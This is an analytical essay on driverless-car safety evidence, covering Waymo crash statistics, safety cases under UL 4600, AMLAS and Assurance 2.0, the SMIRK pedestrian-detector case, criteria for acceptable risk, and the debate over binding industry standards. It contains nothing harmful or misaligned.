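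Still, 40 per cent is a much smaller improvement than the 91 per cent for hitting the vehicle in front. This may be entirely because a careful driver has less control over the car behind. But unexpected braking could also have cancelled part of a larger improvement, and the rates don't show whether it did.

Understanding AI reviewed individual reports of the 45 Waymo crashes between mid-February and mid-August 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 26 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was stationary in 19 of these and moving at less than 3 miles per hour in another 5. Typically, it had stopped at a red light. Phantom braking is therefore unlikely to have caused most of these rear-end crashes, though a car that brakes hard and is hit a second later also counts as stationary. In another crash that year, a Waymo in Phoenix braked for a cat, and several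 cars ran into it and each other. This was not phantom braking, because the Waymo braked for a real obstacle, but earlier detection might have allowed a gentler stop.

Cummings's data end in 2023 and include two companies with worse records, so both accounts may be right about different fleets. Crash reports seldom include how hard the car braked, how long before the impact it braked, or what it had detected, all of which an investigator would need to settle a particular case.

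### What a fleet record says about a network

The 45 serious crashes also show that a crash record contains little information about perception. One happened because a wheel came off. In three, a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter. Understanding AI judged 37 to be mostly or entirely other drivers' fault. Waymo's software may have contributed to the other four. In three of those, another vehicle scraped a Waymo that had stopped in an awkward place. Only the fourth, the crash with the cat, may have involved a detection failure, and one uncertain case in six months is not enough to estimate how often a network misses objects.

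A vehicle can also have a clean crash record despite a weak component. Suppose a robotaxi's camera network misses everyone who wears reflective strips, but its lidar finds them each time. The robotaxi never hits any of them, so its crash rate does not reveal the problem. If the company then sells the camera network to a carmaker that does not fit lidar, its sales brochure can cite the robotaxi's good record, even though the carmaker's vehicles lack the sensor that found the people the cameras missed.

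As Salako and Muhammad mention, ISO 26262 accepts "proven-in-use" arguments for existing components, which let a service record replace some development work. For ASIL D, the standard requires about 1.2 billion hours of service without a relevant incident, and the component must be essentially unchanged. This figure comes from the same calculation as 3/λ, but with 70 per cent confidence instead of 95. Waymo has the largest driverless fleet in America. If its cars average 15 miles per hour, their 270 million miles amount to 18 million hours, far short of the requirement.

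Some serious errors barely affect the crash rate. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists a Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 while children were boarding. If a fleet did this twice a week and one such pass in 1,000 injured a child, it would cause about one injury in ten years, which would be hard to detect against the hundreds of injuries the fleet avoided elsewhere. The error would still be repeated, illegal and fixable, and NHTSA can seek a recall for it however good the overall record is. Driverless cars that block ambulances can also do harm without hitting anyone.

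A crash count also doesn't record how the car behaved afterwards. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that ran over a teenager's foot as the teenager got out of the moving car. The car then stayed in place for more than eight minutes. This appears in the statistics as one injury, just as it would have if the car had moved at once.

A long driving record is better evidence of how often a service hurts people than any set of documents, because a company can complete every document that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for without learning its crash rate. But a driving record cannot replace testing a network against its requirements, because those tests would reveal missed pedestrians before a crash happens.

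### New software and new cities

The formula also assumes that λ stays constant, but developers change the software and where it drives. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet needs about 73 weeks to cover 294 million miles. If a company replaced its perception network during that time, its total would combine the records of two different systems.

More common events, such as injury crashes, give an answer sooner. At the injury rate that Teoh and colleagues measured, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 11 injury crashes in ten weeks. If a new release doubled that rate, the company would expect about 22, which is a large enough increase to notice. If the release doubled the risk only for wheelchair users, the total would barely change.

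Salako and Muhammad say their statistical results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the environment. They cite methods for applying evidence from an old version to a new one, but these methods require some reason to believe the change was an improvement, and retraining a network does not guarantee improvement.

When a company first arrives in a city, it has driven too few miles there to estimate its crash rate precisely. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but this came from two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could plausibly have been anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies. They also left out freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver.

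### Failures recorded without their type

Even a long record from one version of the software can mislead if it lacks detail. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that either allows the car's planned path or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when it should not or by not intervening when it should. Unlike a detailed log, a coarse one records only the number of failures, not the type of each.

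They used conservative Bayesian inference, a method for people who can justify only a few beliefs about a system in advance. In their example, an assessor starts 90 per cent confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions. The method finds the most sceptical conclusion that anyone with that belief could draw from the log. The assessor accepts the monitor once even this conclusion gives 95 per cent confidence that the monitor's error rate is below a chosen limit.

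While the monitor makes no errors, both logs support the same conclusion. The first error lowers the assessor's confidence, and it takes more correct decisions to restore it. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before failing. An assessor using the coarse log would then need roughly 10 billion more, while an assessor who knew the type of failure would need about 10 trillion. The 10 trillion figure assumes that neither type of failure can be rarer than some very small minimum, and without that assumption no number of correct decisions would restore the assessor's confidence.

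Knowing more can make the assessor less confident because it can contradict an earlier belief. An assessor might reasonably have believed that the monitor almost never failed to intervene. A single failure of that type contradicts the belief and suggests that the clean record before it owed much to luck. An assessor with only the coarse log cannot see this contradiction. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that fits the log and using the lowest resulting confidence.

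They also tested the assumption that each decision is independent of the last. The 3/λ formula makes the same assumption about miles. When the assessor doubted independence, a longer run without failures at first raised confidence but eventually lowered it, because a long stretch of easy conditions became a better explanation for the run than a good monitor. A robotaxi fleet that drives the same sunny streets every day could accumulate easy miles like these.

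The numbers in these examples are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad did not convert them into crashes per mile. The public data on driverless cars are less detailed than either of their logs. In nearly every crash description that Teoh and colleagues read, companies had redacted some or all of the text. They want NHTSA to restrict redaction, standardise descriptions of damage, and require companies to report their mileage each month by location and by whether anyone was supervising the car. Federal rules do not currently require companies to report mileage, and the IIHS study could include a crash rate for Waymo only because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

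## The safety case and acceptable risk

Before a new driverless taxi carries its first passenger, the company has no long crash record. Someone has to judge whether the car is safe from track tests, simulations, a hazard analysis and perhaps some supervised mileage. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that judgement. It is usually defined as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment, and the argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces this definition to a British defence standard.

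A safety case includes the reasons for judging a system acceptably safe, so a reader can accept most of it and still reject a particular step. A checklist records that engineers carried out certain tasks, such as testing in fog, and a test report gives the results, but neither explains why those tests are enough. A certificate records an assessor's decision that a product met a standard, usually without the reasons.

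### Pedestrian detection at night

Suppose a company wants its taxis to drive after dark at up to 50 kilometres per hour. Part of its safety case might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On lit streets at night, the car stops for a pedestrian standing in its lane |
| Argument | The car needs 21 metres to stop, so it will stop in time if the network works from 30 metres and never misses more than five frames in a row |
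| Evidence | Brake tests on a track, and 6,000 recorded night approaches with no run of six misses |
| Assumptions | The road is dry, the street lamps give at least 10 lux, and people on the route dress like the people in the recordings |

An assessor can question each part of the safety case. If the approaches were independent, having no failures in 6,000 shows with 95 per cent confidence that the network fails in fewer than 1 in 2,000. A failure rate just below that limit may be far too high for a busy street. The assessor might also know that two cars in the IIHS tests never slowed for a dummy in reflective strips, and ask how many of the recorded pedestrians wore them. If none did, the evidence supports only a narrower claim. The company then has to record more people, rely on another sensor or change where the taxis drive at night.

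### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600 is built around the safety case. Underwriters Laboratories developed it with Philip Koopman, who described it as a set of requirements and lessons learned that inform the contents of a safety case. Much of the standard lists topics, called prompt elements, for the company to consider, including foreseeable misuse and physical damage to sensors. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* warns that these lists are not exhaustive and that meeting every requirement may not produce an adequate safety case.

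The standard leaves many decisions to the company. It sets no pass mark and no benchmark for road tests, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* says that it gives criteria for assessing a safety case but does not prescribe what one looks like. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that a draft of the standard required companies to support their claims about perception with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections.

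The third edition of UL 4600 appeared in March 2023. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) presents lorries as the main addition, but it also lists new requirements on how a vehicle behaves after an incident. About six months later, after a collision, a Cruise car pulled over with a woman still underneath it. A company that followed those requirements would at least have had to explain why pulling over was safe when the software might have misread the collision.

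UL 4600 also covers safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim or assumption in the safety case. For the night-time taxi, the company might assume that at most 1 per cent of its night mileage will be on streets darker than 10 lux, and have the cars measure the light. If the figure rises to 4 per cent after a storm damages the lamps, the assumption has failed, even if nobody has been hurt. The company should then slow the cars on dark streets or show that the detector works there.

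Another useful indicator would be how often the taxi's lidar detects people its cameras missed, which would reveal a weak camera network before anyone was hit.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers similar ground for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to the contents list published by ISO, its main text ends by page 38, while its annexes run for more than 100 pages and consist largely of example solutions. One annex of about 17 pages covers AI. Under the specification, the company has to monitor and maintain the vehicles after release, handle incidents and manage changes. Managing a change includes updating the safety case, so that the company does not deploy a retrained network with a safety argument written for the old one.

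### The safety case for SMIRK

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS; Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains in detail how to argue that a neural network is safe, which neither of the previous documents does. It divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a template for part of the argument, which the team completes with its own evidence. If a stage reveals a problem, the team goes back to an earlier one.

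AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes that the safety requirements for the whole car, including the acceptable level of risk, are correct, and its template records this assumption explicitly. A team could therefore complete all six stages properly while working to the wrong risk target.

SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, has one of the few complete AMLAS safety cases that are public. The safety case's top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the ODD. The argument has one branch for missed pedestrians and another for "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, reduces ghost braking by rejecting images unlike those in its training data. Once it rejects an object, that decision is permanent, and the car does not brake for the object.

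The developers trained the detector on three simulated adults in casual or business clothes. Engineers who had not built it then tested it on about 209,000 images, with a child, a woman in business clothes and a male road worker as the pedestrians.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
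| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* concludes that the complete component met every requirement, but its own figures do not support this. The component fails the written limit for five-frame sequences, which is 1 per cent. The tables of results use a limit of 3 per cent instead, without explaining the difference.

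The averages also do not show which pedestrians were missed. Adding the anomaly detector caused 2,762 more misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were in images of the road worker. By a rough calculation from the published tables, the complete component missed him in about 9 per cent of images within that range, above the 7 per cent limit. The likely reason is that nobody in the training images wore work clothes. The developers checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, but not for the road worker.

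Whole-system tests gave better results. In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, the car braked every time and avoided 23 collisions, including all four with the road worker. In the other two drives, the pedestrian started no more than 20 metres ahead and the car hit them, once at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. In 13 further drives, it never braked for a cone, a cube or any of the other shapes.

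The developers report several other weaknesses. With the anomaly detector on, the component missed 22 per cent of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. The developers switched the anomaly detector off within 10 metres because it was so unreliable at that range. Every simulated pedestrian had the same radar signature, and the scenes contained so little besides pedestrians that the detector had few chances to make a mistake. The developers write that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

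SMIRK's developers removed most traces of who had contributed what, because their industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The developers accept that this weakens the work. A carmaker's lawyers would probably have the same worry about a published safety case, but outsiders could find the problems with the road worker and the 3 per cent limit only because the developers published their tables.

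### Systems that learn by trial and error

AMLAS was designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, but some driving software, including part of Waymo's, learns by trial and reward. This software has no fixed training set to inspect, because its own actions determine which situations it encounters. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method as AMLAS-RL, which replaces the three datasets for training, internal testing and verification with three plans. The training plan covers, for example, the choice of simulator and the conditions for ending each attempt. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

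Imrie and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, avoid an obstacle, and spend little time in danger zones. The verification team ran 500 trials from random positions and another 250 with the vehicle starting close to the obstacle.

| Requirement | Developers' trials | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
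| Spends no more than 20 time steps in danger zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so its plans had to be reconsidered under the process. This supports the method, because a team that tested only random starts would have continued to deployment. The evidence is still weaker than it looks, because the developers' 60.2 per cent comes from 1,000 trials and the true rate could easily be a few points below 60. The requirement is also that the vehicle stay under 20 time steps on every mission, which an average of 15.9 does not show.

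### Assurance 2.0 and Wayve

An end-to-end network is even harder to cover in a safety case, because it has no separate perception and planning parts to make claims about. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) divide the argument by the company's activities instead. One author works at Wayve and the others at the University of Warwick, and they applied the framework to Wayve's driving system.

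Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, adds explicit doubts, called defeaters, to the usual claims and evidence of a safety case. If a company claims that its detector finds pedestrians at night, a defeater might be that no test recording shows anyone wearing reflective strips. The company must either answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

Chen and colleagues identify 15 stages of work, from collecting requirements to updating cars on the road. For each stage, the company argues that its people, tools, methods, materials and organisation are suitable, and that it has measured each of these properly. The full argument has at least 150 parts before anyone adds a defeater, so Chen and colleagues built spreadsheets to track them.

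The three sample tables that Chen and colleagues publish contain no defeaters and no driving results. The evidence that the test planners are competent consists of their CVs and a report on whether they are suitably qualified. Competent staff matter, but a network can miss pedestrians even if qualified people tested it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their current measures are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence. The published part of the Wayve case shows how to organise a very large safety case, but it gives little reason to believe that the car is safe.

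### How safe is safe enough?

Every part of a safety case supports the claim that the system is acceptably safe, so the case depends on what "acceptably" means. UL 4600 defines a product as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as determined in the safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that this gives the author of the case latitude to decide what "safe" means. Developers and regulators mostly use one of three measures of acceptable risk.

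ISO's standards define safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". A risk is unreasonable if it would be unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards. Assessors can therefore consider almost anything, including who bears the risk and how easily the company could reduce it, but the definition sets no numerical limit, so two honest assessors can disagree.

The "safer than the average driver" criterion compares a fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers. It is the easiest of the three criteria to check once the fleet has driven far enough, but it is a low standard because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

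British law has adopted the test "as safe as a careful and competent driver", which excludes careless or incompetent drivers from the comparison. The test can also apply to a single event, by asking whether such a driver would have slowed down beside a row of parked cars. But nobody publishes crash rates for careful and competent drivers, so a company has to estimate them with a model, and the reaction time or speed it assumes for the driver may determine the result.

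The three measures can give conflicting results for the same system. Suppose human drivers in a region would kill 95 adults and 5 children in a year, and an automated system covering the same journeys would kill 42 adults and 8 children. Total deaths fall from 100 to 50, but deaths among children rise by 60 per cent.

The system is clearly safer than the average driver. It fails the careful-driver test if investigators find that an attentive driver would have saved, say, six of the eight children. It might also fail that test on total deaths, since careful drivers might have caused only 40. Whether the risk to children is unreasonable depends largely on its cause. If the network misses small pedestrians because the training data contained few of them, the company could fix this at modest cost, and most people would probably call the risk unreasonable.

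Abbaspour and colleagues list four more specific principles that companies use to set acceptance criteria under ISO 21448. These principles also give conflicting results when applied to the same system.

| Principle | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Globally at least as good (known by its French initials, GAMAB) | Total risk no higher than with the existing system | Passes, with 50 deaths instead of 100 |
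| Positive risk balance | Benefits that outweigh any new risks | Passes, if an adult's death and a child's count equally |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Every reduction in risk whose cost is not grossly out of proportion | Fails, if better training data would protect children at modest cost |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | Added risk to any individual far below the lowest natural death rate, often set at 1 in 100,000 a year | Passes, if the region has a million children |

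A serious argument for allowing the system on the road anyway is that keeping it off for a year would prevent 3 deaths among children but result in 53 more among adults. Opponents reply that the children and their parents never agreed to this trade-off, and that the company chose the training data that put the children at greater risk. There may be a third option. If most of the additional child deaths happened near schools at the start and end of the day, the company could exclude those streets at those times and keep most of the benefit.

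A top claim about total deaths is too weak on its own. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up all of a product's risks, which prevents a company from approving many small risks that are unacceptable together. But one group can be worse off even when the total is acceptable, so the top claim, like the requirements for a detector, needs separate limits for different groups.

The choice of measure also affects the test data. In the Swedish accident figures that SMIRK's developers used, people under 20 made up 27 per cent of the pedestrians in accidents but only 12 per cent of those who died. The developers based their mix of simulated pedestrians mainly on deaths, and 12.5 per cent of the simulated pedestrians were children. A team that gave equal weight to every accident would have included about twice as many children.

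### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The person who writes a safety case usually works for the company that wants to sell the car, and knows the conclusion before writing the argument. Nancy Leveson, the engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who developed the hazard analysis that Kou and colleagues used, argues that this invites confirmation bias, because engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and may overlook the rest. She wants them to look for ways the system could be unsafe. Citing her 2020 white paper on safety arguments, Chen and colleagues add that the usual diagrams show how an argument is organised, not whether its content is valid, and that engineers sometimes draw them to document decisions they have already made.

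The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's recent safety case had failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. He proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to direct attention to what might go wrong.

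One remedy is independent assessment, which UL 4600 covers. An outside assessor has less reason to favour the safety case's conclusion, but may still read the case carelessly. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave severely criticised for failing to do its job. SMIRK's verification engineers had not built the detector, yet they too concluded that it met every requirement.

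Recording doubts explicitly addresses the bias more directly, because it makes looking for problems part of the author's job. If SMIRK's developers had been required to list reasons the anomaly detector might be harmful, an obvious one would have been that it may reject people whose clothes are unlike those in the training data, and they could have confirmed this from their own tables. But the author still chooses which doubts to record. The method would be considerably stronger if an assessor could add doubts and stop the company from deleting them unanswered.

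Another advantage of monitoring in use is that the company sets the threshold before it knows the result. If a safety case predicts that dark streets will make up 1 per cent of night mileage and the cars record 4 per cent, the safety case is wrong, however well argued it is. But this evidence arrives only after the public has been exposed to the risk, and it covers only the assumptions that the company listed. If clothing was not among them, no indicator will track it, and the first sign of trouble with reflective strips may be a collision.

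## Should industry safety standards be binding?

No federal law in the United States requires a company to write a safety case for its robotaxis, or to follow ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or UL 4600. Philip Koopman, the main author of UL 4600, wants Congress to change that. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, argued that the government should make companies follow the safety standards their own industry has written. The argument for doing so has four premises:

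1. Competition leads companies to put cars on the road too early.
2. Regulators lack the staff and knowledge to write detailed technical rules for learned systems.
3. Industry experts have already written suitable standards.
4. Following those standards lowers the risk of a crash.

If all four are true, there is a good case for a law that requires conformity and independent checks of it. Koopman believes all four are. Missy Cummings agrees with him about competition and regulators' lack of expertise, but she wrote in IEEE Spectrum that agencies "should not defer to industry for solutions".

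Koopman's list also included ISO/SAE 21434 on cybersecurity and SAE J3018 on the safety of road tests. He wanted companies to run a safety management system too, which is a set of processes for finding, controlling and monitoring risk. Companies would certify their own conformity. Koopman also called for independent assessment, but he did not specify in his testimony who would carry it out. The Department of Transportation had proposed a similar framework in December 2020. Brookings noted in 2024 that NHTSA had not finalised it, perhaps because it was unclear how the agency and the courts would enforce a duty to have a safety case.

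### Pressure to release early

A robotaxi company has to show its investors progress before its money runs out. Koopman told Congress that this gave companies a huge incentive to cut corners and "bet on getting lucky" until the next round of funding. Cummings also predicted that companies would cut corners to reach the market quickly unless regulation improved. Both warnings came in 2023, a few months before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, the automation engineer Steven Shladover writes that Cruise valued fast expansion over safety. Unlike the other leading robotaxi companies, it had no chief safety officer or effective safety management system.

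As a result, California suspended Cruise's permit, the company took its whole fleet off the road, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis. The fear of such losses, along with lawsuits and insurance premiums, gives every company a reason to be careful. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told the Senate that state juries push manufacturers to keep up with new technology when federal standards fall behind (*Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, 2026).

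Liability is a weaker deterrent for a company that could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a start-up worth $20 million can launch now or spend six more months testing. Launching now would earn it an extra $2 million but add a 5 per cent risk of a crash that causes $80 million of harm. The expected harm is $4 million, so waiting would be better overall. But the start-up cannot lose more than the $20 million it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 million, which is less than it would gain by launching now.

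Compulsory insurance could correct this, because an insurer covering the full $80 million would charge at least $4 million for the extra risk. But the insurer would have to know that the risk was 5 per cent, and a new fleet has driven too few miles for anyone to estimate it. Insurers can estimate the risk of an established fleet. The reinsurer Swiss Re studied 3.8 million miles of Waymo's driving and found 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers. A rich owner does not guarantee caution either, since Cruise belonged to General Motors throughout.

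Koopman adds that product liability claims over this technology are expensive and hard to pursue, and that some state laws shift responsibility away from the manufacturer. Recalls can also be slow. On his blog, Safe Autonomy (2021), he counted eleven crashes between Teslas on Autopilot and emergency vehicles in the three and a half years before NHTSA acted.

The industry's best reply is Waymo's record. Koopman said in 2023 that no independently vetted data showed a safety benefit from automated driving, and the IIHS study has since supplied such data for injuries in the cities where Waymo drove most. But Cruise operated in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo, and the same rules did not make it careful. The premise about competition therefore holds for some companies but not others. That is enough to support Koopman's argument, because a legal minimum matters mainly for companies that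 would otherwise fall below it.

### Can regulators write the rules themselves?

Hardly anyone disputes that NHTSA is short of experts. Smith calls it a "tiny" agency with an already impossible mandate, and says it needs both specialists in particular technologies and people who can take a system apart and question its assumptions. Even the companies' trade body asks Congress to give NHTSA more money.

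Cummings thinks the government can fix the shortage by raising pay, placing officials in university laboratories, and giving scholarships to students who agree to work for the government for a few years. She says such people would be easy to recruit, which seems optimistic when robotaxi companies are hiring them aggressively too. Koopman also wants NHTSA to hire faster, but he would not wait for the new staff. He rejects the complaint that officials know too little to regulate, because the industry has already decided which standards make sense and written them.

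A regulator could avoid much of the difficulty by testing how cars behave. An official can put a dummy in reflective strips in front of a car without knowing the network's weights. NHTSA has chosen this approach. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said he wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In the federal rulemaking agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, the agency promises "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests of driving abilities. The League of American Bicyclists has asked for a "vision test", a minimum standard for detecting, identifying and responding to people outside the car, according to CleanTechnica (2025).

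Koopman argues that tests alone are not enough. Existing federal tests fix the air temperature, road temperature, speed and tyre pressure, so they can confirm that a car has a feature, but not that the feature works in every condition the car will meet. He writes that engineers have known for decades that "you don't get safety by testing" in computer-based systems, and that testing is a spot check on good engineering. Cummings puts much more weight on testing, mostly in the real world, which she calls the key to reducing hidden errors.

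The IIHS night tests support both views. An earlier, narrower test missed the Honda CR-V's trouble with reflective strips, but another external test, using different clothes, exposed it.

A shortage of experts also weakens the case for requiring conformity. Binding standards would spare NHTSA from writing technical rules, but the agency would still need people who can judge how well a company has followed the standards. If nobody there can judge whether a set of training images is adequate, for example, its inspectors can confirm only that the company has a document describing the images.

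### Standards written by the companies they would bind

In 2021, Koopman answered the complaint that existing standards do not suit self-driving cars. ISO 26262 covers the motors, brakes and computers, ISO 21448 explicitly includes automated driving, and UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle. None of them requires lidar or any other particular technology, and all allow companies to skip clauses that do not apply.

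He contrasts them with the federal rule that specifies which symbol must warn a driver of low tyre pressure. That rule is written for a car with a dashboard and a driver, although its purpose is to get underinflated tyres filled. A rule that stated only this purpose would also work for a car with no driver's seat.

Companies influence these standards heavily. According to the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, its early members were Ford, General Motors, Toyota, Uber's self-driving division, Daimler, Honda and Volkswagen, along with SAE. A Ford executive told METRO Magazine that the group wanted to speed up "standards that can lead to rule making". SAE's industry arm convened that group and now has public money for similar work. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that in July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium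 with it to develop performance standards for self-driving cars. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, responded that the consortium should not replace binding federal requirements.

Koopman, who sits on the American voting committees for the main standards, replies that the process is open. Committees spend thousands of hours on drafts, comments and ballots, and by his account anyone who wants a say gets one. This addresses the charge of secrecy better than the charge of industry influence, because a carmaker's staff can attend long meetings more easily than a cyclists' group can. Koopman also argues that the standards cannot be too burdensome, since companies help to write them and would object to anything that disrupted existing practice. If he is right, the standards are manageable partly because they require little that those companies were not already doing.

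In 2021 Koopman could not find a carmaker that unambiguously claimed its vehicles conformed to ISO 26262. The Chinese company GWM came closest, conforming to several parts of the standard but not those on hardware and software design. Companies often said instead that they followed the "spirit" of the standard. Koopman suggested that lawyers may not want to commit a company to something nobody requires, or that the company may be cutting corners. Making conformity compulsory would change either situation.

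Citizens would also have to buy the standard to find out what the law required, unless the government paid for free public access. Keeping the law up to date is harder. If a regulation cites the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, companies must follow that edition until the agency amends the regulation, even after the next one appears. If the regulation cites "the latest edition", a private committee can change people's legal duties. A list of relevant standards can become outdated quickly. ISO published its first specification for AI in road vehicles 17 months after Koopman gave his list in testimony.

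Carmakers also complain that government rules are outdated. Cain (2026), testifying for them in the House, gave the example of adaptive headlights, which dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle other drivers. Congress told NHTSA to base its rule on an existing SAE standard. By Cain's account, the agency wrote a rule that still keeps the technology from American drivers, years after drivers overseas got it. The example is a reasonable warning about slow rulemaking, but it also supports Koopman's plan, because the carmakers object that NHTSA departed from designs the industry had agreed on.

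### Does conformity reduce crashes?

Koopman's evidence that standards work comes mainly from other industries. He lists aviation, rail, chemicals, power, mining and factory robotics among those that follow their own safety standards. He told Congress that industries using computers in life-critical roles had found no other viable way to be safe. He gives no figures comparing companies that conformed with those that did not.

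As Koopman points out, flying became much safer after regulators and airlines stopped waiting for crashes before they acted. But engines, pilot training and collision warnings improved over the same decades, so the trend does not isolate the effect of software standards. Aviation also provides a counterexample in the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after false sensor readings led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The software met its specification, which let it act on a single sensor. Koopman cites the MAX as a warning about competitive pressure, but it equally shows that software can meet its requirements and still be deadly.

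Chase, the president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, cites the best-known figure for cars, NHTSA's estimate that vehicle safety technology saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Federal standards require much of that technology, such as seat belts and airbags, and testers can check it in a crash laboratory. The estimate is good evidence that binding rules can save lives, but it is little evidence about rules on how engineers should work.

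Even directly comparing the crash records of companies that follow standards with those of companies that don't could mislead. Smith argues that the best guide to a car's safety is the trustworthiness of the company behind it. If he is right, trustworthy companies may both follow standards and have fewer crashes, and forcing a careless company to produce the same documents might not make its cars much safer. The Nimrod's safety case is an example of the documents a reluctant company might produce.

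The comparison would also need a lot of driving. Suppose one fleet had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, the rate that the IIHS study found for Waymo, and conformity made another fleet's rate a third lower. Researchers would need roughly 400 million miles from each fleet to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, which is probably more than Waymo has driven in total. Researchers could get an answer sooner by comparing near misses or recalls, if companies reported them consistently.

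Some campaigners would judge companies by their safety results, whatever process they followed. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* describes a proposal published in June 2026 by Families for Safe Streets, a group founded by people whose relatives were killed or seriously injured in traffic. Before full-scale deployment, a company would have to show that its cars were at least ten times safer than human drivers on average. Even Waymo would fall short on injury crashes, since its rate in the IIHS figures was about a fifth of the human rate. In the same figures, human drivers in those cities had about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles and 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. To show a tenfold improvement with 95 per cent confidence, a new company would need to drive about 20 million miles without an injury crash, or about 1.4 billion miles without a fatal one.

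Koopman makes a smaller claim for conformity in his written answers to likely questions from Congress. He says it would create a "presumption" that a car is probably safe enough, but that the cars must also not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in a way that would count as negligent in a human. A presumption is about as much as the evidence can support. A team that has to look for hazards will probably find more of them than a team that doesn't, but nobody in this debate has quantified the difference.

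### Disclosure and independent checks

The companies accept some binding rules. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association represents Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, Uber, Volkswagen and about 30 others, though not Tesla. In February its chief executive asked the Senate to have NHTSA require a safety case for every commercially deployed system (Farrah, 2026, *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*). The company would describe the system, how it drives and how it responds to a crash, along with its engineering methods, safety record and test evidence. It would also have to explain how the car recognises the limits of the conditions it was designed for (its ODD), detects vulnerable road users and emergency workers, obeys traffic law and reaches a safe state when it cannot continue.

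This goes much of the way towards Koopman's position, but Farrah named no standard that the safety case would have to meet and asked for no independent assessor. The company would hand over the document only "upon request". He also proposed a national incident database with strict protection for confidential business information. Companies would not have to report crashes that caused less than a minimum level of damage.

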